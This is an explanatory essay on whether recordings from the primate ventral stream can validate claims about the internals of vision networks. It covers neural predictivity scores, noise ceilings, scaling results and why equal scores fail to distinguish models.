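# What Primate Visual Neuroscience Can and Cannot Validate About the Internals of Vision Models

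## The ventral stream, vision networks and the claims to be checked

Vision networks are computer programs that learn from large collections of pictures to recognise what a new picture shows. The ventral stream is the chain of brain areas that supports the same ability in monkeys and people. From 2012 onwards, vision networks began to rival primates at identifying the main object in a photograph. Neuroscientists soon found that activity inside the networks could predict the responses of ventral stream neurons to the same photographs better than any earlier model could. Kar and DiCarlo (2023) review that decade of work in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* and treat modified versions of these networks as the leading scientific hypotheses about how the ventral stream works.

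One can also try the inference in the opposite direction. Interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside trained networks, but they have no independent standard against which to check their findings. Neuroscientists have recorded from the visual cortex since the middle of the last century. If a network's internals agree with those recordings, then perhaps the recordings can confirm what the internals are. Whether they can depends on the specific claim about the network, and on several steps between predicting the recordings well and confirming that claim.

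### From V1 to IT

Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the primary visual cortex at the back of the head, and from there through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, which lies along the lower side of the temporal lobe. Each neuron on this route has a receptive field, the patch of the visual scene in which a stimulus can change its firing. Receptive fields widen from stage to stage, and responses start later. Kar and DiCarlo give these typical values for the centre of gaze, where a thumb held at arm's length covers about two degrees:

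| Area | Width of receptive field | Delay after the image appears | What neurons typically respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | about 1 degree | about 50 ms | edges and bars at a particular angle |
| V2 | about 2 degrees | about 60 ms | textures |
| V4 | about 4 degrees | about 70 ms | curved contours |
| IT | about 10 degrees | about 90 ms | complex shapes, faces, bodies |

The last column simplifies a good deal, since much of it comes from experiments with small sets of hand-made stimuli. It holds up fairly well in V4, where *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* located some patches of cortex whose neurons respond to smooth curves and others whose neurons respond to corners. It describes IT less well. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, show a neuron that responded strongly to about a tenth of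 213 object images, and the images in that tenth had nothing obvious in common. They regard this neuron as typical and neurons sharply tuned to a single object as exceptions. Yet IT also contains several small regions where neurons respond more to faces than to other things, with macaque studies reporting between three and six or more. Researchers also dispute how strictly the areas form a hierarchy. *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* presents human evidence against a strict one beyond the first sensory stages.

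Recognition is hard because the same object, such as a car, produces a different pattern on the retina with every change in distance, angle or light. In V1, no simple rule can separate the responses to all these views from the responses to other objects. By the time signals reach IT, comparing a fixed weighted sum of a few hundred neurons' firing rates with a threshold is enough. DiCarlo and colleagues point out that the stages in between reformat information about the object so that a weighted sum can extract it, but cannot add information that the retina lacked. There is also causal evidence for IT's role in recognition. Damage to IT can impair a monkey's ability to tell complex objects apart (though some studies found no deficit), and artificial stimulation of IT neurons biases what the animal reports seeing.

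### Electrodes and scanners

Most of the detailed evidence comes from macaques, because they recognise objects about as well as people do and experimenters can place electrodes in their brains. An electrode records spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal, with a precision of about a millisecond. A fine electrode placed close to a cell can isolate a single neuron. An implanted array, a chip a few millimetres across with dozens of needles, often picks up several neighbouring neurons on one channel. The source of one channel's signal is called a neural site, whether it is one neuron or several.

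Single-neuron recordings can reach regions where arrays are hard to place, but arrays can record responses to more images. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* uses one dataset of each kind. Its single-neuron recordings come from V4 and the front of IT, the highest level of the ventral stream. Its array recordings come mostly from further back in IT, where arrays are easier to place, and cover about ten times as many images per site. More recently, Papale, Wang and colleagues used arrays to record responses in V1, V4 and IT to more than 25,000 photographs for *An extensive dataset of spiking activity to reveal the syntax*. The experiment used 15 arrays in two macaques, according to *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*, which reuses the data. The monkeys only looked at the pictures, each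 shown for 200 milliseconds. Most pictures appeared once, but 100 were shown 30 times each. These repeats measure how much a neuron's response to the same image varies, which is needed to tell how good a prediction could possibly be.

Most of the human data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), because it needs no surgery. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity with a delay of several seconds. It averages over small cubes of tissue, typically about two millimetres on a side, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Scans can locate a face region, and experimenters have used them in monkeys to decide where to put electrodes. But a scan alone cannot show whether a strong average response to faces comes from nearly every neuron in a cube or from a minority that responds strongly.

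### Layers, units and directions

A vision network is a stack of layers made of units, which interpretability papers often call "neurons". In a convolutional network, the design behind the first successful brain comparisons, each unit takes a weighted sum of the activity in a small window of the layer below and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Copies of the same unit cover the whole image. Neuroscience inspired this arrangement. In V1, neurons with the same selectivity recur at every position in the visual field. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's output fits the examples, without anyone specifying what the units in the middle layers should respond to.

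For any one image, a layer with *n* units produces *n* numbers, which define a point in an *n*-dimensional space. A direction in that space specifies a weighted sum of the units, and a single unit is the special case in which all the weight falls on one entry. A feature is a property of the image that a unit or direction responds to, such as a vertical edge, fur or a face. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, but explains when to expect features to line up with units. If a layer applies a nonlinear step to each unit separately, as convolutional layers do, the units' axes are privileged, and there is some incentive for features to align with them during training. Transformers, the architecture behind current language and multimodal models, pass a running total of activity from layer to layer, and this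 total has no privileged axes. One could mix all its entries by an invertible transformation and undo the mixing in the next set of weights without changing what the network computes.

Even when a network has privileged axes, a single unit may respond to unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Superposition is a proposed explanation for such units. A network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like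 faint activity in others, but there is little interference when features are sparse, that is, rarely active. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a miniature network that had to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

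A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity **x** as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of directions:

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …

Here **b** is a constant, each **d** is a direction, and each f is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of that dictionary entry for a given input. Training penalises the error of the reconstruction and the total size of the f values, and the second penalty pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a small language model with 512 units in the layer studied. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries, and many of the entries were easier to interpret than the units. But the reconstruction leaves things out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites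 a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced a layer's activity with the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary. The model's performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

How much superposition real networks contain is again an open question. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), offered as a working hypothesis, attributes the muddled late units of Inception v1 to its architecture and to weak tools. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary architectural improvements, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's units easy to interpret. For language models, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that units form as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,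 Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. Anyone making a claim about a model's internals therefore has to specify whether it concerns units or directions.

### The missing answer key

Researchers might label a unit "face" because they see faces in all the images that most excite it, but this procedure doesn't test whether the label is right. Sharkey and colleagues list several ways such labels go wrong. The method yields plausible labels even for directions chosen at random. Labels also depend on the pool of examples. Human annotators gave the same direction in the language model BERT very different meanings when the examples came from different datasets. People also tend to see their own concepts in the network, which may be using others. For example, some image classifiers recognise elephants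 by the texture of their hide, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

Researchers can test a unit's label by using it to predict the unit's activity on new images, or by switching the unit off and checking whether the expected change follows. Passing these tests gives some reason to trust the label, but if the network learned its own weights, there is no list of correct labels to compare it with. Such lists exist only for networks whose workings people fixed in advance, for instance by setting the weights by hand or compiling a known program into them, and these are mostly toy networks. For networks that learned their weights, recordings from the brain might provide the missing comparison.

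### Five things one might mean by "a face feature"

When researchers report a face feature in a late layer of a vision network, they could mean any of five things, and evidence for one may not support another.

They may mean only that the layer contains information about whether a face is present. In practice, this means that some weighted sum of the layer's units separates pictures with faces from pictures without, including pictures that were not used to choose the weights. The restriction to a weighted sum is essential because the raw pixels and the retina also contain the information. Without it, the claim would be true of every layer that has not discarded the information. An information claim does not identify any particular unit or establish whether any later layer uses the information.

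A similarity claim is about distances, in this case that a layer's points for two different faces lie closer together than its points for a face and a clock. This claim can be false even when the information claim is true. A layer might separate faces cleanly from everything else and still place a face seen from the front nearer to a round clock than to a face in profile. Distances also don't determine what individual units do, because rotating the whole cloud of points preserves every distance but may completely change the activity of each unit.

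A feature claim is an assertion that a particular unit or direction represents something, such as faces. To support it, researchers need to show that the unit responds to faces across changes of pose, size and lighting, and that it does not respond to anything else. Someone who tested the Inception v1 unit only on pictures of animals would conclude that it detects cat faces, and would miss its response to the fronts of cars, which refutes that label.

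A computation claim is about how the network arrives at the feature. For example, the face unit might respond when earlier units detect eyes, a nose and a mouth in the right arrangement, or it might add up patches of skin-like texture with hair above them. The two procedures would give much the same answers on ordinary portraits but different answers on a face with its features scrambled. Evidence for such a claim has to come from the weights and the intermediate steps, or from images designed to separate the candidate procedures. A dictionary of directions is not enough by itself because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, it describes the activity that enters and leaves a mechanism but not the mechanism itself.

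Finally, the researchers may claim that the network's behaviour depends on the feature, so that if they remove the face direction from the layer's activity, the network detects people in photographs less often or not at all. A network could contain an accurate face feature that later layers don't use, because clothing and posture are already enough to detect a person. People who want to monitor or edit a model usually need a dependence claim. Such a claim does not require the others, since researchers can disable a group of units and see the behaviour fail without knowing what the units represented.

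### The argument from brain alignment

The argument that neuroscience can supply the missing answer key starts from an encoding model, which is a network layer together with a fitted mapping from its units to a neural site. If the encoding model predicts the site's responses to new images well, the layer earns a high score for neural predictivity. Five premises then lead from the score to the internals of a model that somebody cares about:

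1. A high score shows that the layer and the brain area represent the same things.
2. This sameness reaches individual features, so that particular units or directions in the network correspond to particular neurons or directions in the brain.
3. It also reaches the computation that produces those features.
4. Neuroscientists know what the neurons represent.
5. What holds for the tested models holds for the frontier model of interest.

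Therefore, recordings from the ventral stream can validate claims about the internals of that frontier model.

Few people defend this argument explicitly, but anyone who offers a high score as a reason to trust a feature label relies on most of it. Suppose the late layer with the supposed face feature predicts a face region in IT very well. If the score establishes shared content, it supports the information claim and the similarity claim, which are both about the whole layer. To support the label on one direction, the researchers also need the premise about individual features, because the layer might match the region even if the labelled direction has no counterpart there. The premise about computation would let them say how the network detects faces. It would also lend some support to the dependence claim, because IT contributes to what a monkey reports seeing, and if the network and the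 brain ran the same process from image to report, a stage that mattered in one should matter in the other.

The premise about neuroscientists' knowledge is needed because a match with a neuron can label a unit only if somebody already has the right label for the neuron. As for the last premise, experimenters compute these scores on networks they can inspect and run on thousands of images, and many of those are image classifiers of modest size. The models that raise the most pressing safety questions are far larger, take in text as well as images, and often belong to companies that do not release the weights.

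## How neural predictivity is computed and what the scores show

The argument from brain alignment starts from a high neural predictivity score, so its strength depends on what that score measures. Most laboratories follow the same basic procedure. They fit an encoding model to one neural site, test it on new images, and correct the result for noise in the recording. They repeat this for every site and layer, then combine the results into one number.

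### Predicting one site

Experimenters show a monkey a set of images, usually many times each, and count the spikes at each recording site in a short window after an image appears. They average over the repeats to get one response per site for each image. They then feed the same images to the network and store the activity of every unit in the layer.

A convolutional layer can contain hundreds of thousands of units, while the recordings may cover only a few thousand images. An ordinary linear regression with a weight for every unit can fit the training responses perfectly, including their noise, and then predict responses to new images poorly. One remedy is partial least squares, which compresses the layer's activity into a small number of weighted sums, chosen to covary as strongly as possible with the neural responses, and runs the regression on those sums. Brain-Score, the field's best-known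 benchmark, adopted this method in 2018, and *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) still uses it, with 25 sums.

The other common remedy is ridge regression, which keeps a weight for every unit but penalises large weights. For each site it finds the weights **w** and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − **w** · **z**ᵢ − b)² + α‖**w**‖²

where yᵢ is the site's response to training image i, **z**ᵢ is the layer's activity for that image, and α sets the size of the penalty. Researchers choose α by trying out several values within the training images. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, use ridge regression, and for their largest comparisons they first shrink each layer's activity to 30,000 numbers by multiplying it with a fixed random matrix. On the networks they checked,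 this made almost no difference to the scores.

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) fit the weights on 90 per cent of the images and predict the responses to the remaining 10 per cent, repeating this for ten different splits. They score the predictions by their Pearson correlation r with the recorded responses. The score is 1 if the two have an exact increasing linear relationship and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Because r ignores overall scale, doubling every prediction would not change the score.

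Each site gets its own weights, so a layer scores well if, for each site, *some* weighted sum of its units predicts the responses, even if no single unit behaves like the site. The test closely resembles the information claim about faces, with a site's firing rate in place of the label "face". The mapping runs only from network to brain, so it does not measure how well the neurons would predict the units (reverse predictivity).

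### The noise ceiling

A neuron's response to the same image varies between repeats, and a model given only the image cannot predict that variation. A raw correlation of 0.54 might therefore be poor for a neuron that responds consistently but excellent for one whose responses vary widely. Interpreting the score requires the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach on the same data.

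Suppose a site's true average responses have variance V across images, and a single presentation adds noise with variance N. Averaging over n presentations cuts the noise variance to N/n. The share of the variance in the averaged responses that comes from the images is the reliability:

R = V / (V + N/n)

If one ran the whole experiment twice, the two sets of averaged responses would have a correlation of R, which is below 1 because both sets contain noise. A perfect model's predictions contain no noise, so their correlation with either set would be √R, which is the noise ceiling.

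In practice nobody runs the experiment twice. Researchers split the repeats at random into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages across images. Each half contains only n/2 presentations and is noisier than the full average, so the resulting correlation r½ is lower than R. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

R = 2r½ / (1 + r½)

If the two halves of a site's data correlate at 0.68, the site's reliability is 1.36/1.68, or 0.81, and its ceiling is √0.81 = 0.9. An encoding model with a raw correlation of 0.54 then has a corrected correlation of 0.54/0.9 = 0.6. Squaring this gives the share of explainable variance that the model accounts for, which is 36 per cent. Dividing the share of all variance that the model accounts for (0.54², or 29 per cent) by the share that is explainable (81 per cent) gives the same result.

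So a paper might report the same fit as 0.54, 0.6, 29 per cent or 36 per cent, and comparisons between papers go wrong when readers overlook which measure each one uses. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, point to another common mistake, treating the reliability itself as the highest possible correlation. For the site above, this would mean dividing by 0.81 instead of 0.9, raising the corrected correlation to 0.67 and the share of explainable variance to 44 per cent with no change in the model or the data.

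The ceiling depends on both the neuron and the experiment. If the reliability of 0.81 came from averaging 50 presentations, then the noise variance in a single presentation is almost twelve times the signal variance, and the ceiling for predicting single presentations is only 0.28. This is why experimenters repeat their test images many times even when they can show each training image only once, as Papale and colleagues did.

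Ceilings are also estimates and can be wrong. Maier and colleagues derived formulas for how four common estimators behave and found that existing methods set the ceiling too low in various settings, which makes the corrected scores too high. One estimator, for instance, is inaccurate if the way a site responds to the images drifts between repeats, perhaps because the animal's internal state changes. This error shrinks with more repeats, so it should matter less for macaque recordings with 30 or 50 repeats than for human scans with three.

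### From many sites and layers to one score

Researchers repeat this procedure for every layer and usually report the layer that predicts a brain area best. Earlier areas tend to be best predicted by earlier layers. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* examines a convolutional network in which layers in the first half predicted V4 better and later layers predicted IT better. The best layers reached median corrected correlations of 0.95 in V4 and 0.88 in IT. But the V4 values had a standard deviation of 0.30, which suggests that some sites scored above 1. Scores can easily exceed 1 when the ceiling is estimated, though they could not if the true ceiling were used.

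Choosing the best of many layers using the same data that produce the final score inflates the network's score, since some layers do well by chance. Gokce and Schrimpf reused data this way, but they checked their results against Brain-Score's private recordings and found almost perfect agreement. Gokce and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing layers using only the training images.

Even a fair choice of layer may not carry over to other data. Gokce and colleagues ranked each network's layers by how well they predicted early, middle and late stages of the visual system, once with human fMRI data and once with the macaque recordings of Papale and colleagues. The two rankings correlated at 0.83 for the late stages but only 0.54 for the early stages, so the layer identified as a network's "V1 layer" may differ between datasets.

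The last step is to summarise the scores across sites. Brain-Score takes the median, while other studies take the mean. Many also discard unreliable sites first. A published score therefore describes a typical site among those that respond consistently. If the late layer with the supposed face feature has a median corrected correlation of 0.7 in a face region, half the sites fall below that value, and the layer may hardly predict some of them.

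### From Yamins to Brain-Score

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) launched this line of work by showing that networks trained to recognise objects could predict IT responses, although nobody had fitted the networks themselves to neural data. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) explain that this impressed neuroscientists because a network trained only to classify objects predicted the neurons better than one trained from scratch to predict them. The result suggested that the demands of recognition had shaped the ventral stream. It also raised the hope that neuroscientists could simply wait for engineers to build better networks. Later work complicated the inference about recognition by showing that networks trained without object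 labels also predict the ventral stream well.

The recordings behind that result became the field's standard test. Majaj, Hong and colleagues described them in a 2015 paper showing that weighted sums of IT firing rates can predict how well people recognise objects. Two macaques with electrode arrays in V4 and IT passively viewed 5,760 grey-scale images, each for 100 milliseconds and typically about 50 times. The images are computer renderings of 64 objects from eight categories, at varying positions, sizes and angles, pasted onto unrelated natural backgrounds, which affect the scores. Gokce and Schrimpf use a version with 2,560 images, 88 V4 sites and 168 IT sites.

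Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues launched Brain-Score in 2018 to standardize such comparisons. Anyone can submit a network to this online leaderboard, which scores it on neural recordings and behavioural experiments. Brain-Score keeps some of these private so that nobody can tune a network to them. It uses the Majaj recordings for V4 and IT, and the responses of 102 single neurons in V1 and 103 in V2 to images of textures. The platform now has dozens of experiments, according to Linsley and colleagues.

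Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, estimates that networks account for only about half of the variance in IT neurons and that scores have stayed at a similar level for ten years. The results in Gokce and colleagues fit this estimate. Nine very different networks reach corrected correlations between 0.69 and 0.75 on the Majaj recordings, which are high scores for the field but correspond to only roughly 48 to 56 per cent of the explainable variance.

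### More training, with diminishing returns

Networks may simply need more training. This is hard to test with existing networks because they differ in many ways at once, so Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 of their own. They varied the architecture, the number of units and layers, and the number of training images, from one per category up to the full ImageNet and EcoSet collections. They scored each network on V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on its behaviour, by checking whether it confused the same objects as primates do in 240 test images. All scores are fractions of the highest value that the data allow.

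They then fitted curves to the results. With C for the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in units of 10¹³, the curves are

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 / C^0.16

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 / C^0.06

Some values of these curves make the difference plain:

| Operations used in training | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
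| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| limit of the curve | 0.48 | 1 |

Neural alignment improves little after the first few steps, while behavioural alignment keeps improving. The behavioural curve's limit of 1 is tentative, because a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. The levelling off of neural alignment is better supported, as it appeared in every architecture they tried and in networks trained without labels.

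Architecture alone gave certain convolutional networks fairly high neural alignment before any training. Transformers started lower and needed much more data to catch up. Training on varied photographs improved alignment, while training on handwritten digits barely helped. Additional training raised scores for IT more than for V1 and V2. For the best neural and behavioural alignment from a given compute budget, the amount of data should grow faster than the size of the network, roughly as the budget to the power of 0.7 for data and 0.3 for network size.

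In these experiments, the networks' mistakes kept becoming more primate-like after their activity had almost stopped doing so. Human-like mistakes alone are therefore not a reliable sign of brain-like internals, which matters for the argument from brain alignment.

### More recordings for the mapping

The plateau at 0.48 comes from one set of benchmarks. Gokce and colleagues extended the analysis to eight datasets, three of electrode recordings from macaques and five from humans. The human datasets came from fMRI and from electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which pick up brain activity from outside the skull. Larger networks and more training images improved the scores on all eight datasets, with diminishing returns. Scores levelled off higher for electrode recordings and fMRI than for EEG and MEG, even after correction for noise.

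They then kept the networks fixed and varied the number of images used to fit the *mapping*. Using more images raised the scores more than anything else they tried. Over the range they tested, each doubling of the number of images added a roughly constant amount. Their fitted curves level off above 0.9 for the recordings of Papale and colleagues and around 0.8 for the largest fMRI dataset. For the other four datasets in this analysis, the curves approach 1, but only far beyond the range of the data. On the recordings of Papale and colleagues, replacing the linear mapping with one that can weight parts of the image differently depending on their content also raised the average corrected correlation, from 0.80 to 0.85.

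By comparison, changing the networks improved alignment only slightly. Gokce and colleagues trained one transformer further to predict neural responses and classify images at the same time. Its average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its classification accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent.

A neural predictivity score therefore depends on the network, the mapping and the recordings. The network might have predicted some of the missing half of the variance in IT if experimenters had shown the monkey more pictures. So a middling score doesn't prove that the layer lacks something the neurons have, and a higher score doesn't prove that a new network is more brain-like unless the mapping and the recordings stayed the same.

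### Do more accurate networks predict IT less well?

Gokce and Schrimpf found that neural alignment rises with a network's accuracy at recognising objects and then levels off. Gokce and colleagues found the same when they averaged over brain areas and datasets. Linsley and colleagues have claimed since 2023 that alignment with IT *declines* beyond a certain accuracy.

In two sets of IT data, networks predict neural responses better as their accuracy rises, up to a point, and then worse. On Brain-Score, which uses the Majaj recordings, scores rose until networks classified about 70 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly and explained about half of the neural variance. Among more accurate networks, scores fell. The trend line runs through the best-scoring networks at each level of accuracy, so it shows the best performance at that level rather than the average. The other dataset comes from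 recordings in the back part of IT while monkeys looked at different spots in natural scenes. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of publicly available networks on it, of which 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. Scores again rose with accuracy and then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues suspect that the most accurate networks succeed by using visual cues that primates don't use. In a separate experiment, people marked the parts of a picture that they considered most useful for recognising the object. Above a certain level of accuracy, the more accurate a network was, the less its most important regions matched the ones people had marked. Some networks relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the marked regions,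 the networks also became better at predicting IT. This result supports their explanation more strongly than the trend alone does, because it comes from an intervention.

Still, the evidence for a decline is narrower than the evidence for a levelling off. Publicly available networks differ in architecture, training data and training method all at once, and Linsley and colleagues found no design choice that explained the differences in alignment among the more accurate ones. The networks that Gokce and Schrimpf trained under controlled conditions show no fall in average neural alignment. Gokce and colleagues also held back a dozen much larger public networks as a check, some of them trained on two billion images, and these followed the same flattening curves. An average over several areas could hide a fall in IT, so these findings don't necessarily contradict the decline that Linsley and colleagues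 reported. The safest reading is that accuracy beyond about 70 per cent brings little or no gain in IT predictivity, and that some of the methods engineers used to raise accuracy may have reduced predictivity. Either way, a frontier model's greater ability is no reason to assume that it resembles IT more closely than an ordinary image classifier does.

Results for V1 are broadly similar. *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* (Mendki, Srivastava and Soni, 2026) compared models with fMRI responses of eight people to 515 pictures. For V1, the most modern networks did no better, and sometimes worse, than HMAX, a model of the visual system that researchers designed by hand in 1999. For IT, the modern networks still did better than HMAX.

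In *Ventral Stream Responses to Inanimate Objects are Equally Aligned with AlexNet (2012)*, Torres Diaz and Alvarez (2025) compared AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, with the leading networks on Brain-Score and with DINOv2, a much newer and larger network. None of them scored higher than AlexNet in any of three stages of the visual system, and in most cases AlexNet scored significantly higher.

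Torres Diaz and Alvarez fitted no mapping, so this was not a test of neural predictivity in the sense used so far. They used fMRI scans of ten people looking at 72 inanimate objects on white backgrounds. They computed how dissimilar the responses to each pair of objects were, once in the brain and once in the network, and correlated the two lists of dissimilarities. This method tests the similarity claim rather than the information claim, and it cannot raise a network's score by giving more weight to the network's most useful units. They also note that AlexNet has no such advantage on a larger fMRI dataset that includes animals and people.

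Corrected correlations from Gokce and colleagues show how much AlexNet's standing depends on the recordings, even when the procedure is the same:

| Network | Majaj recordings (V4, IT) | Papale recordings (V1, V4, IT) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-152, a much deeper convolutional network | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B, a transformer trained without labels | 0.71 | 0.80 |
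| Qwen3-VL 2B, a small vision-language model | 0.73 | 0.80 |

AlexNet scores about the same as networks built a decade later on the Majaj recordings, but it comes last on the newer recordings, which cover several times as many images. The other four networks score within about 0.01 of each other on the newer recordings, although they differ in architecture, training and whether they learned from text.

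## Why a high score does not single out a model

The argument from brain alignment begins by treating a high score as evidence that a layer and a brain area represent the same things. A small invented example shows how this can fail. Suppose a neuron's firing rate equals x₁, the degree to which a picture looks like a face, and does not depend on x₂, the amount of fur in the picture. Model A has one unit that outputs x₁ and another that outputs x₂. Model B also has two units, but they output x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Four pictures might give these values:

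| Picture | Neuron (x₁) | Fur (x₂) | Model A's units | Model B's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait of a person | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Cat's face | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Fur coat | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Linear regression on model A gives the face unit a weight of 1 and the fur unit a weight of 0. On model B it gives each of the two units a weight of ½, because ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) = x₁, where x₁ is the face unit's response and x₂ is the fur unit's. Both regressions predict the neuron's response exactly for every possible picture, so both score 1, and no further recordings from this neuron could distinguish the two models. Yet someone labelling units would find a face unit in model A but none in model B, where one unit responds to faces and fur alike and the other's response rises for faces and falls for fur.

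The same is true of layers of any size. If **M** is an invertible matrix, a layer with activity **Mz** can reproduce every prediction made from a layer with activity **z**, provided the weights **w** change to (**M**ᵀ)⁻¹**w**. The penalty on large weights in ridge regression favours some of these layers over others, but it treats a layer and a rotated copy of it equally. Model B is a rotated copy of model A, apart from a change of scale and a mirror flip.

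A perfect score does not settle the similarity claim either. A third model, C, with units x₁ and 10x₂, also predicts the neuron exactly. In model A, the portrait is equally far from the cat's face and the clock, but in model C it is ten times as far from the cat's face as from the clock. The score supports only the information claim, which holds for all three models.

The standard scores do not limit how many units the encoding model may use, but such a limit could separate models A and B. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* tries this by using a penalty to set most weights to zero, then refitting the responses from the few remaining units. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and have equal variance, a limit of one unit leaves model A's score at 1 and lowers model B's to 0.71.

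### Networks that tie

Real networks can also get similar scores even when their architectures differ. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, scored 15 networks on Brain-Score's macaque recordings. Eleven were convolutional and four were transformers, which can compare distant parts of an image directly instead of working through small windows. The standard deviation of the scores was only 0.016 for IT, 0.021 for V2 and 0.023 for V4. The scores differed clearly only for V1, where the top three networks all had a first stage that engineers had designed to imitate known properties of V1.

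*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) reports much the same result with fMRI data from human IT. Every architecture did equally well after training and fitting to the data. The fitting improved alignment by 124 per cent, so the features in their original proportions matched IT far less closely than the final scores suggest. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) cites this result and a 2024 paper by Conwell and colleagues as evidence that flexible comparisons with neural data can make qualitatively different networks indistinguishable. The mapping can make up for many differences between layers because it has thousands of adjustable weights for each site.

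Networks may also tie because they have learned much the same thing, in which case similar scores are correct. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions of activity in networks of varied design and found some that recur across architectures and training tasks. Some encode simple image statistics and others encode meaning. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, broke down the similarities between objects in 162 networks into a small number of dimensions and counted how often each one reappeared. Networks with more of the widely shared dimensions predicted macaque IT better. Architecture, training task, training data, size and performance all failed to explain which dimensions became universal.

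These findings give the first premise some support, since they suggest that networks and brains share content that does not depend on the details of any one network. But they also mean that a high score may reflect what a network shares with most others, so it cannot confirm a feature specific to the network under study. Networks can also score equally well without having converged. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading networks which predicted brain activity about equally well performed differently when they had to synthesise images that control neurons' firing.

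### Layers that vary in many directions

A layer can also score well simply because its activity varies in many directions. Researchers measure this by its effective dimensionality. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the layer's activity along its principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activity varies along them. A common definition is

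effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If 100 directions have the same variance, the result is 100. If one of the 100 carries 90 per cent of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the result is about 1.2, even though the layer has the same number of units.

Ridge regression makes this matter. Along each principal component, the penalty α shrinks the fit to the training responses by the factor

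nλ / (nλ + α)

where n is the number of training images. With 1,000 images and α set to 1,000, a direction with a variance of 9 keeps 90 per cent of its contribution, while a direction with a variance of 0.01 keeps about 1 per cent. A layer might therefore contain exactly the information a site carries and still score badly, because that information lies along a weak direction. Reducing α would recover it, but would also let the regression fit more of the noise. A layer with many strong directions has an advantage here, since there is a better chance that some combination of them follows the site.

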